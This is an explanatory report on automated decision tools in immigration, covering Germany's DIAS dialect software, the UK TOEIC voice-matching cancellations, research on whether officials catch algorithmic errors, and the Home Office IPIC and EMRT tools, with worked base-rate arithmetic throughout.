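Suppose that BAMF tests 1,000 applicants and 100 of them misstate their origin. This 10% is the base rate, the share of people tested who have the property the test looks for. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time for both groups. Its results would then contradict 85 of the 100 applicants who misstate their origin and 135 (15%) of the 900 who tell the truth.

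| Invented numbers | Contradicted | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating their origin | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Telling the truth | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 people whom the software contradicts, only 85, or 39%, are misstating their origin. A caseworker who knows nothing else about such a person should therefore think they are more likely than not telling the truth, even though the test is "85% accurate". Far more people tell the truth than misstate their origin, so a small error rate among the truthful produces more contradictions than a high detection rate among the rest.

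The result depends heavily on what share of applicants misstate their origin. If 300 of the 1,000 did, 71% of the contradictions would be correct, but if only 20 did, 10% would be. BAMF doesn't know the true share, because it uses the software on people whose origin it cannot establish by other means.

The 22% in the example matches the share of unsupportive reports in 2022, but this doesn't show that one applicant in ten misstated their origin. Other combinations of honesty and accuracy also produce 22%. If *A* is the software's accuracy for both groups and *c* is the share of people it contradicts, the share *p* who are misstating their origin must be

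*p* = (*c* − (1 − *A*)) / (2*A* − 1),

and the share of contradictions that are correct is *pA* / *c*. With *c* fixed at 22%, the recognition rates that the government has given at various times lead to very different conclusions.

| Accuracy for both groups | Share misstating their origin | Correct contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 12% |
| 85% | 10% | 39% |
| 87% | 12% | 48% |
| 90% | 15% | 61% |

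If the recognition rate is 80%, nearly nine in ten contradictions would be wrong, and if it is 87%, about half would be. Without a more precise estimate of that rate, it is therefore unclear how reliable a contradiction is.

The assumption that accuracy is the same for everyone is also false. If the software were 85% accurate for truthful applicants, it would contradict at least 15% of people even if nobody misstated their origin. But only 9% of reports were unsupportive in the first half of 2024, and only 3% for Moroccans in early 2022. The error rate for honest speakers in those groups, at least as caseworkers recorded it, must have been well below 15%, though it may be well above that for other groups.

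How often the software catches people who misstate their origin depends on where they really come from. The Levantine group covers Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the software cannot distinguish a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian from a Syrian. Suppose 50 of the 100 people misstating their origin in the example come from a country in the same dialect group as the one they claim. The software contradicts 15% of them, only by mistake, and 85% of the other 50. In total, it contradicts 50 of the 100, along with the same 135 truthful people, and the share of its contradictions that are correct falls to 27%.

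### Border regions, mixed speech and long journeys

The software's categories are more sharply divided than the dialects themselves. A man from Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria may truthfully say where he is from and still sound more Iraqi than Levantine. A good analyst would know this and say that his speech fits either side of the border. DIAS gives a probability for each of its models, and a caseworker with little training has to realise that an "Iraqi" result does not contradict the man's claim to be from Syria.

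Many people also speak more than one variety. The *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* point out that families in multilingual societies often use several every day, and that speakers switch between them partly without noticing. People also adapt to whoever is listening. An applicant who has just heard an interpreter give instructions in a more standard form of Arabic may keep using it on the telephone, out of politeness or to be understood.

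A long journey can also change a person's pronunciation. Someone who left Sudan as a teenager and spent six years in Egypt before reaching Germany may have picked up Egyptian vowels. When members of parliament asked about changes in speech over a lifetime, the government replied that the software concentrates on phonetics, so a person's command of the language makes no difference. That reply does not address changes in pronunciation.

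These applicants can make the overall results worse even if they are a minority. Suppose that 200 of the 900 truthful people in the example come from border regions or have mixed speech, and that the software is right about only 60% of them. It wrongly contradicts 80 of these 200, plus 105 of the other 700. The share of contradictions that are correct drops from 39% to 31%. The 200 are less than a quarter of the truthful applicants but receive 43% of the false contradictions.

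BAMF says that it uses DIAS only for people who speak one of the dialects in its models. But as Verfassungsblog points out, officials who already knew an applicant's dialect would have little need for the software. The people with the most complicated backgrounds are hard to screen out in advance. BAMF could fairly answer that people without papers may also be more likely to misstate their origin, which would make a contradiction between the software's result and their stated origin more reliable evidence of a false claim. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without testing the software on such people whose origin later became certain.

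### The office's reply: the result only guides questions

The government's main defence of DIAS is that its results do not determine asylum decisions. In 2022, the government told the Bundestag that the results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin and have no value as proof. It declined to give an error rate for the same reason. Caseworkers use the report to prepare specific questions for the interview and must give the applicant a chance to respond to any contradiction. Riemer and colleagues note that BAMF's internal rules forbid caseworkers to grant or refuse protection based on the report alone.

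The base-rate example supports part of this defence. A report that contradicts the applicant's claim raises the chance of a misstatement from 10% to 39%, which is poor evidence for a refusal but a good reason to ask another question. The man from Deir ez-Zor could then explain where he grew up and how people talk there. A supportive report lowers the chance to 2%, which could spare an honest applicant some suspicion.

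The refusal to give an error rate is less convincing, because a caseworker who doesn't know how often a clue is wrong cannot give it the right weight.

BAMF has also described the tool to its staff in stronger terms. An internal instruction, *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says that speech analysis can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin. In 2018 the government praised the software, saying that dialect is often the only clue to where applicants come from apart from their own statements. If so, the file may contain little else to outweigh a wrong result.

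In exceptional cases, BAMF can order a full expert analysis, with a new recording, if serious doubts remain after the interview. But it does not count how often it does this, and the government listed as one of the software's benefits that it had made many of these expensive reports unnecessary. The software has therefore partly replaced the better analysis that could have corrected its errors. The government also said in 2018 that it did not know how many applicants were refused after the software's result failed to support their stated origin, so it could not show that the software affected only the interview questions.

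Manzotti objects that BAMF runs the software before applicants have had a chance to explain their background, and finds it hard to believe that the result doesn't prejudice the interviewer. It would be better to ask about nationality itself, such as where the applicant's parents held citizenship or whether the applicant had tried to obtain documents. A quiz about local geography has the same weakness as a dialect test, because it also measures where someone has lived, not their nationality.

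The defence may become harder to sustain if the method spreads. The European Union Agency for Asylum announced in 2023 that it wanted to build a shared language detection tool, backed by a pool of human analysts, as part of a ten-year project. Manzotti expects border officials to use such a tool during the EU's new pre-entry screening, although the screening law does not mention language analysis. Officials have at most seven days to complete screening at the border, and the nationality they record can lead to a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. If they used the tool at this stage, its result would affect how the authorities handled the claim before a caseworker had asked any of the questions it was supposed to guide.

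## Voice matching and the cancelled English test results

German officials say their dialect software only helps them choose interview questions. In Britain, the Home Office cancelled people's visas based on voice-matching software, which looked for the same voice in English tests under different names.

The exam was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), set by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). From April 2011, the Home Office accepted it as proof of English for student and other visas. On 10 February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed undercover footage of proxies taking the speaking test while the registered candidates stood aside, and of an invigilator reading out the answers to a multiple-choice paper.

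The fraud was real and large, although some later accounts call the test investigation wholly wrong. The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) quotes evidence from the criminal trials that followed. Universal Training Centre in Watford promised a "guaranteed pass" for £500, and proxy test-takers earned £50 per exam. A spreadsheet from the centre's computer had a second name in brackets beside 145 of 795 tests. Courts had convicted 25 people by 2019, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

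### How ETS looked for proxies

When a proxy sits the test for several candidates, the same voice is recorded under each of their names. ETS therefore ran its recordings through software that measured the resonances of each speaker's vocal tract and flagged recordings that seemed to share a voice. ETS said it had set a conservative threshold for a match, but did not disclose the threshold. It also withheld details of the software because of a confidentiality agreement.

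If the software compared every recording with every other, it made about 2.2 billion comparisons. If it mistook two different speakers for the same person once in a million comparisons, it would have produced about 2,200 false matches. The second check was therefore very important: two trained listeners in the United States each reviewed every flagged case. The Home Office told the Upper Tribunal that ETS classed a test as "invalid" only if the software and both listeners agreed that a proxy had taken it.

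ETS then looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some tests. It labelled tests "questionable" if they showed signs of irregularity, and many other invalid results from the same centre could be enough. It "released" the remaining tests, accepting them as genuine.

| Stage | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| All tests, Britain and overseas, 2011 to 2014 | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 |
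| Confirmed by the listeners | 33,735 |
| British tests: invalid | 33,663 |
| British tests: questionable | 22,476 |
| British tests: released | 2,222 |

These figures from the National Audit Office count tests, and some people took several. The often-quoted 97% combines the invalid and questionable British results, so it isn't the share of tests in which anyone had confirmed a proxy's voice. The auditors found that ETS may have classed 462 more tests as invalid than the listeners had confirmed. If so, ETS did not always follow the rule that all three checks had to agree. The Home Office could not say how many results ETS had reclassified.

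### What the Home Office checked first

Officials decided whose visas to cancel, but they cancelled the visa of every person with an invalid result whom they could identify. They wrote to these people, telling them to leave the country immediately. People with questionable results kept their visas and had to retake an English test and attend an interview only if they wanted an extension.

In June 2014 five civil servants, none with expertise in voice recognition, visited ETS in the United States and listened to a small number of recordings. The Home Office had legal advice that ETS's evidence was sufficient, and it cancelled visas for two years before commissioning an expert review.

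Analysis of the test scores supported the suspicion of mass fraud. About 92% of the invalid speaking tests had the scores of fluent speakers. But the National Audit Office found no evidence that the Home Office had looked for innocent people among the accused. In 100 of the invalid tests, the supposed proxy spoke English too poorly to qualify for study in Britain. Thousands of people under suspicion also had low marks in the multiple-choice papers, though this is weaker evidence of innocence, since a candidate could have used a proxy only for the speaking test.

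By March 2019 the Home Office had taken action against 25,115 people whose records carried a TOEIC flag. At least 11,000 had left Britain, about 2,500 of them by force, though the flag was not the reason in every case.

### What the two listeners added

ETS began with 19 listeners who had experience of comparing voices, then added about 70 more to cope with the workload. The Upper Tribunal's *Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2017) reports two speech scientists' views of the listeners. Philip Harrison, whose evidence applicants relied on, said that a forensic expert needs at least a master's degree, ideally followed by one or two years of supervised casework. Peter French, whom the Home Office instructed, accepted that the listeners typically had two or three days of training followed by a period of mentoring.

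French still considered the listeners clearly better placed than untrained people. They had heard many foreign accents while working on another ETS exam, and their training covered roughly the features of speech that an expert would compare. ETS told a court that it had assessed new listeners and let go a few who fell short. The listeners left no visible notes, so nobody could later find out why they had accepted a particular match.

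According to the auditors, the two listeners reached their verdicts independently, so neither could copy the other. Their mistakes could still be related, because both judged recordings that the software had already matched, and two speakers with very similar voices might fool both listeners.

Suppose each listener wrongly accepts one false match in five, close to the error rate that Harrison gave in court for human voice analysis at its best. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of the false matches. If they always make the same mistakes, both will accept 20%. The table applies both rates to the 58,464 tests that the software flagged.

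| False matches by the software | False matches both listeners accept | Tests wrongly confirmed | Share of all confirmed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 47 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 20% | 234 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 468 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 2,339 | 6.9% |

The 2% comes from ETS's pilot of voice matching on its other exam. French estimated that if the same rate applied to TOEIC, false positives after the listeners' check would be "very substantially less than 1%". The 20% is the upper end of the range Harrison suggested for the software. Neither man knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed, and neither could listen to many recordings.

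The listeners rejected 42% of the flagged cases, which suggests that they were not just deferring to the software. French took the rejections as a sign of caution. But the listeners rejected more than 24,000 matches, and if only 2% of the software's matches were false, only about 1,200 of those rejections could have been correct. The rest would have been real proxies. Alternatively, the software may have done much worse on TOEIC than in the pilot, in which case French's estimate started from the wrong figure.

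ETS could have measured how often its listeners wrongly confirmed a match by mixing in recordings it knew came from different people. It did not, so the true error rate is unknown. The scale of the fraud does support the Home Office's case, because a match is more likely to be right where cheating was common, though this support is weaker at centres where few proxies sat the test.

### Why the tribunal rejected the evidence in 2016

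The Home Office first had to produce enough evidence of dishonesty to call for an answer, which lawyers call the evidential burden. It then had to prove dishonesty on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). In March 2016, in *SM and Qadir*, the Upper Tribunal held that the department had narrowly met the evidential burden but had not proved that the two appellants were dishonest.

The Home Office's main witnesses were two officials, Rebecca Collings and Peter Millington, who had no qualifications in voice recognition. The tribunal found that the department depended entirely on ETS for information, and that the delegation to the United States had uncritically accepted everything ETS reported. The judges could weigh this against Harrison's evidence and the appellants' own testimony.

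Judges on judicial review could not weigh the evidence in the same way. Mohd Nawaz, a Pakistani student, challenged the Home Office's decision of 18 March 2016 to cut short his permission to stay. The Upper Tribunal refused to hear his oral evidence and asked whether the Home Office had acted fairly on the evidence it had. The tribunal relied partly on French's report, which French had signed a month after the decision. It concluded that the lack of notes did not make the process unfair, because the Home Office had offered Nawaz his recording so that he could have it analysed.

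Even so, the Home Office's representatives conceded at a hearing in January 2017 that neither ETS's classification nor the expert evidence could prove by itself that someone had cheated.

### Why it accepted the evidence in 2022

DK and RK, two Indian nationals, had each applied to stay in Britain with a partner. The Home Office refused both applications because ETS had classed their earlier TOEIC results as invalid. This time the Upper Tribunal found the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" to prove fraud unless the applicant produced a credible answer.

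The tribunal had more evidence than in 2016, including French's report, the criminal trials and testimony from a Home Office analyst who had studied the data. It reasoned that knowing thousands of people had cheated made an accusation of cheating much more plausible. It also thought that ETS had no motive to exaggerate the fraud, since a large scandal would damage its reputation. But the APPG on TOEIC, a cross-party group in Parliament, points out that ETS was under criminal investigation at the time, so it may also have wanted to look thorough.

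The judges put the false positive rate at 1%, or possibly 3%, and called the voice matching "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". They credited the 1% estimate to Harrison, the method's main critic, although the 2017 case and the auditors' account show that this low estimate was French's. The tribunal had no new measurement of the listeners' mistakes.

Even on the tribunal's figures, between about 340 and 1,000 of the invalid British results would be wrong. This is compatible with its legal conclusion, because a result that is right 97% of the time easily meets the balance of probabilities in a single case. But a department that relies on more than 30,000 such results can still harm hundreds of people.

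DK and RK had both obtained their recordings, and neither recognised the voice as their own. They therefore had to argue that ETS had attached somebody else's recording to their names, so the error rate did not decide their appeals.

### Could the recording belong to someone else?

Peter Sommer, a professor of digital evidence, and two other computer experts, one of them working for the Home Office, examined this possibility in 2016. Sommer's evidence to Parliament, in Bindmans' *TOEIC Common Documents*, describes their findings. ETS had designed its controls mainly to stop candidates cheating alone, not dishonest staff at the centres. Staff could have changed files or entered false data, and a single session could include both honest candidates and people who had paid for a pass. The voice records that ETS supplied also lacked the candidates' identity numbers, which would have allowed a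 cross-check.

The tribunal replied that all this showed how errors could happen, but not that any had happened. Sommer himself thought accidental errors very unlikely. A corrupt centre would make sure that the proxy's result went to the customer who had paid for it. It would have no reason to help an honest candidate for free, since anyone who failed would have to pay for another test.

This is a good argument against widespread mix-ups, but it is weaker against occasional ones. Sommer had suggested that careless staff might not mind which recording went with which name as long as the paying customers passed. An honest candidate who received a proxy's high score would have had no reason to complain.

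A correct match also doesn't always show that the candidate wanted a proxy. Bernita Basnet, a witness at one of the criminal trials, spoke good English and went to New London College to take the test herself. A woman sat down beside her and insisted on doing it for her, despite her protests.

### How an applicant can answer a match

The recording is the best starting point because an applicant who recognises their own voice can have an expert compare it with a new sample, to test directly the claim that a proxy spoke. But ETS began giving recordings to the accused only in 2016, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, two years after removals had started. Lawyers for students told the auditors that ETS provided short clips, without the original data on when and where it had recorded them.

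If the voice belongs to someone else, the applicant needs a credible and detailed account of the test. The tribunal disbelieved DK partly because he remembered ten to twelve candidates when there had been 27, and because he had noticed nothing wrong although 20 of them used proxies. RK's first speaking score had been too low for her visa. The Home Office then received a better score from a second test. She said she had never taken that test, and she could not explain who had sent the score.

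Good English is not enough to show that a student did not cheat, because people who could pass may still cheat to be certain of the result. Evidence about the particular test session can help either side. In one case before the Upper Tribunal, the Home Office showed that ETS had invalidated 72 of the 125 tests taken at a Leicester college on the day in question. One student told the auditors that his bank records showed he was in London on a day when the Home Office said he had taken the test in Leicester. Officials replied that a proxy could have taken it for him.

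People with a TOEIC flag won roughly 3,600, or about 40%, of the first-level appeals that judges had decided by March 2019. Many won on grounds other than innocence, such as family life in Britain. The Home Office analysed only its first 385 defeats. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in 57% the department had failed to prove cheating.

### Remaining cases and redress in 2026

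Since 2022 the courts have made it much harder to challenge the evidence as a whole. In May 2022 the Court of Appeal followed *DK and RK* and ruled for the Home Office in another TOEIC case, reported in the New Law Journal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Akter and others* (2022). The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions*, still available in May 2026, tell staff that another tribunal would need substantial fresh evidence to depart from *DK and RK*.

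Individual disputes continue. In a case with a 2025 case number, the Home Office complained to the Upper Tribunal that a judge had doubted a voice match without good reason and overstated the chance of a false positive. In another Upper Tribunal case, it appealed after a first-level judge found its allegation false and allowed the applicant to stay, partly because of the "historical injustice" he had suffered.

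Judges can therefore still clear individuals, but there appears to be no general scheme to reopen old cases or compensate people the Home Office wrongly accused. After *DK and RK*, the department told Parliament that it saw no need for "any major change" in its approach, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office* records. The Home Office did recover some of its own costs in 2018, when the ETS subsidiary that ran the British tests agreed to pay it £1.6 million. The department estimated that it had spent £21 million on the affair.

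## Do officers catch the tool's mistakes?

Immigration agencies seldom know how often their staff catch a tool's mistakes, just as ETS never measured how many false matches its listeners let through. Researchers studying other public services have come closer to measuring this. Two researchers invented cases in which a score conflicted with other evidence, and another team studied a child-protection office whose software had accidentally displayed wrong scores.

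### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch high school, where ordinary citizens can serve. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

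The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a bad one. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score over the written evaluations. Automation bias would make people do this more often when they think the score comes from an algorithm.

The table shows the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent.

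| Study | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| March 2020, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The first study found no automation bias. Most people in both groups sided with the personnel officer and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The second study gave the same result, and the difference between the groups was still negligible when the researchers combined the two samples.

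The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For about half the participants, the researchers changed the low-scoring teacher's surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her more often than they dismissed a teacher with a Dutch name and the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people show this tendency whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a person.

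The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and it is no longer significant when people who misread the task are excluded. It also comes almost entirely from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Based on the published percentages, about 25 of 194 people in that group dismissed El Amrani, compared with 12 of 193 when the teacher had a Dutch name. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced the score, the figures were 22 of 189 and 23 of 216. The paper points out that the contrast between the two groups could be chance, but the results are also compatible with little or no selective adherence to algorithms.

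The third study repeated the experiment with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies, and the result was nearly the opposite. The civil servants followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm, and they were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name.

The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that included nationality as a factor to choose benefit claims for manual checks, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant distrust of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination,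 at least for a while. They also accept that participants may have wanted to look fair, since a government-owned programme ran the survey.

Under either explanation, how well an immigration agency's officers catch the tool's mistakes would depend on recent news. Officers who distrust algorithms after a scandal may reject good recommendations along with bad ones, and they may become less vigilant over time.

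The experiments apply less to immigration work than their large samples suggest. They compare trust in a machine with trust in an expert, and people can be equally careless with both. No teacher in the exercise was really the worst, so the researchers could not count mistakes. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, and they made only one decision, with no backlog and no manager asking why they had rejected the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more after working for some time with a system that is usually right. Earlier researchers had found automation bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day.

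### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect deserves an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. It estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home and how likely to be reported again. If the removal estimate reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

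The county later discovered that some database queries were returning zeros, so the tool was calculating scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which workers had no discretion.

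Workers did pay attention to the tool. They still sent about 45% of all calls for investigation, but they chose different ones. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label based on the corrected data, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

However, the hotline staff sometimes departed from the tool's score. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled by mistake. They were better at catching mistakes when the tool understated the risk. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline staff had good reasons for departing from the score.

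This is the most encouraging evidence for the agencies' position, because trained staff made these decisions about real families, but it still leaves a good deal of error. Workers investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. A wrong label meant only that the correct score fell below the cut-off, so some of those families probably needed a visit anyway, and the 57% isn't a rate of mistakes. Even so, an agency could hardly use this evidence to claim that wrong labels are harmless.

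The workers also may not have realised that a particular score was wrong. They had heard the caller and could open the family's records, and they may have given that information more weight than the score. That protected individual families but did not expose the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed it if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. They add that showing those facts could have had the opposite effect, by making workers less inclined to look at the original records.

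Hotline workers were good at spotting understated risk, but they showed no clear sign of resisting overstated risk except at the very top of the scale. This matters for immigration because a tool that wrongly labels someone dangerous or dishonest overstates risk. The workers probably caught one kind of error better because they feared missing an abused child more than ordering an unnecessary visit. An officer deciding whether to release a detainee similarly fears releasing someone dangerous more than detaining someone unnecessarily.

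Other professions show the opposite tendency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where clerical errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. An agency therefore can't assume that human review corrects overestimates and underestimates equally.

### How this fits with Green's conclusion

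Two years later, Green reached the harsher conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, based on what the review calls the "vast majority" of research. Few of the 41 policy documents in the review referred to evidence about how people work with algorithms, and those that did usually expressed doubts, especially about over-reliance. Ten concerned two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal courts and at the Allegheny hotline.

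The hotline results don't refute Green, because the disagreement is partly about what "reliably" means. A worker who corrects some of the tool's errors makes the service better than full automation would. But an agency that treats that worker as the main protection against a bad tool needs to know how many errors get through, and in Allegheny a substantial number did.

The evidence of selective adherence is also stronger from American courts than from the Dutch surveys. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. In Allegheny, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers widened existing disparities by following the tool differently for black and white children.

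The people in these studies were Dutch citizens and civil servants, American judges, and staff at a child-welfare hotline, none of whom decided immigration cases. Hausman's study of ICE does concern immigration officers, and it shows that detention decisions changed when the tool's advice did. But it could not show whether officers caught errors, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. Applying the other studies' results to British or German caseworkers therefore takes some guesswork about which conditions are similar.

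### Why reviewers do well in one place and badly in another

The hotline workers probably succeeded mostly because they had information independent of the tool. The fault affected the tool's calculation but not the call or the underlying records. A German caseworker looking at a DIAS percentage is in a worse position, since few caseworkers can judge an Arabic dialect by ear. Mistakes are even harder to catch if the tool and the officer rely on the same faulty record, because checking the file then seems to confirm the mistake.

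The type of task also matters. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with a right answer that a person could in principle find, such as reading cockpit instruments or diagnosing a patient. In forecasts of human behaviour, they have more often found the opposite problem, people ignoring a tool's good advice after seeing the tool make a mistake. Immigration tools are used for both kinds of task. An officer can look up whether someone's visa has expired but not whether the person will abscond, so whoever is supposed to catch a false forecast may never learn that it was false.

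De-Arteaga and colleagues report that earlier studies linked over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. Participants in the Dutch experiments had as long as they liked to consider three teachers. Visa officers in Istanbul averaged just over three minutes per decision, which leaves little time to find a reason to disagree with the software.

Making it harder to disagree with a tool doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory case, and they still declined about a third of them. They may have felt sure enough to ask because they had just heard the caller's account. An officer with only a vague doubt has a weaker case to make to a manager and may accept the recommendation. Managers can also affect whether staff are willing to risk disagreeing. In the ICE data, supervisors increasingly overruled officers who released people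 against the tool's advice.

Experience may also matter. The county had trained its call workers to decide without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. If not, an agency's reviewers could do well in an early test, but the agency could gradually lose that skill as experienced people leave.

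### What Britain's enforcement tool asks of an official

The Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) on people liable to detention or removal. IPIC lacks several of the conditions that helped in Allegheny. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* comes with redacted copies of internal Home Office documents, including a data protection impact assessment, separate reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, and training material for staff who supervise people on immigration bail and for a directorate responsible for sanctions.

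The tool applies "business rules" that officials wrote in advance. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, its inputs may include a person's name, nationality, health, vulnerabilities, criminal convictions and history of detention. They also include "associations data", which link the person to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. The tool uses these inputs to set priorities for casework and produce recommendations, which inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments. Privacy International had earlier found that the training materials also mentioned bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which Europeans already living in Britain could keep their right to stay after Brexit.

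Accepting a recommendation takes less work than rejecting it, partly because officials only have to explain rejections. An auditor could therefore read why officials disagreed with the tool, but often couldn't tell whether they had considered a recommendation before accepting it. Officials also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. An official who accepts a recommendation and has second thoughts the following week may be too late to change the decision, even though they could still have changed a rejection.

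Errors in the department's own records are a particular danger. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which people were listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Suppose a woman has permission to stay, but the database shows that it has lapsed. A rule that selects people without permission would select her, and an official who checked the same database would find the recommendation confirmed. Checking the file helped in Allegheny because the records were right and the calculation was wrong. Here the official would need to see her original grant letter or ask her. She could correct the mistake more easily than anyone, but people subject to IPIC were not told how the department used it in their cases.

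Officials can also filter cases by ten criteria, including location and nationality. Privacy International argues that filtering by nationality may be direct discrimination. Filtering this way could also make review harder, because an official who works through a list of people from one country has no cases from other countries to compare them with, and would struggle to notice if the rules treat that country more harshly.

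Privacy International has a good argument about the design, but its published summary of the complaint doesn't say how often officials accept the recommendations or how often the recommendations are wrong. The group says the documents "seemingly reveal" a practice of accepting recommendations with limited oversight. The manuals show that officials could easily accept recommendations carelessly, but not how many do, and the Allegheny workers show that some people make the effort to disagree.

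### Reviews of people who wear a GPS tag

The Home Office has a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), for people it has released on immigration bail with a GPS ankle tag. Officials must review the tagging every three months, and the EMRT recommends whether the person should keep wearing the tag. The usual alternative is a "non-fitted device", which the person carries and must use to submit biometric information several times a day. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* gives the department's figure of more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. We can't tell how long officials spent on each review without knowing how many officials did them.

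The tool also calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the ankle tag before moving to the other device. Privacy International argues that software alone makes this part of the decision. If that is right, the official's later review comes too late to correct a wrong score, which has already set the earliest date on which the official could recommend the change.

According to Privacy International, the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. The group has published three review forms, for people who stay on the tag, people suitable for a non-fitted device, and people who already have one. None has a title about ending the monitoring altogether, though the department may have other forms for that.

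The tool's compliance data may also mislead reviewers. Privacy International says it uncovered an unpublished policy under which any period when a tag is out of contact seems to count automatically as a breach of bail. For example, if a man's tag lost its signal for two nights because of a faulty battery, the tool could count two breaches and recommend keeping him on the tag. The reviewer would see a poor compliance record that seemed to justify the recommendation. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to know that a "breach" can mean a technical failure and find out what happened on those nights.

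The Home Office did not carry out a separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT and relied on the one for IPIC, on the grounds that the two tools work similarly. That reasoning is plausible for the accept-or-reject step, but much less so for a score that determines how long someone wears a tag.

### Why a low override rate proves little

If the Home Office announced that officials rejected 5% of IPIC's recommendations, that figure could arise in very different situations. The table shows three invented offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations. It assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision.

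| Invented office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful officers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 10 |
| Poor tool, unread files | 200 | 10 | 40 | 5% | 230 |
| Poor tool, one-sided officers | 200 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 150 |

In the second office, officers reject one recommendation in twenty at random to look diligent. They make more mistaken decisions than the 200 they would have made by accepting everything. In the third office, half of the tool's errors are too harsh and half are too lenient. Officers look only for the lenient errors and catch half of them. All 100 harsh errors go through, but a manager who checked only the overrides would find no mistakes, because every override is correct.

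The arithmetic behind the table is simple. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that officers reject, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject, the override rate is

*r* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The agency knows *r* but none of the other three. A high rate is just as ambiguous. ICE's managers nevertheless took a high rate as a sign that their detention score was flawed.

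De-Arteaga and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion because they had a separate measure of which labels were wrong. Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory labels. That rate alone doesn't show whether they caught mistakes, but they overrode 43% of the wrong labels, and therefore less than 34% of the right ones. They were somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong.

### How an agency could measure it

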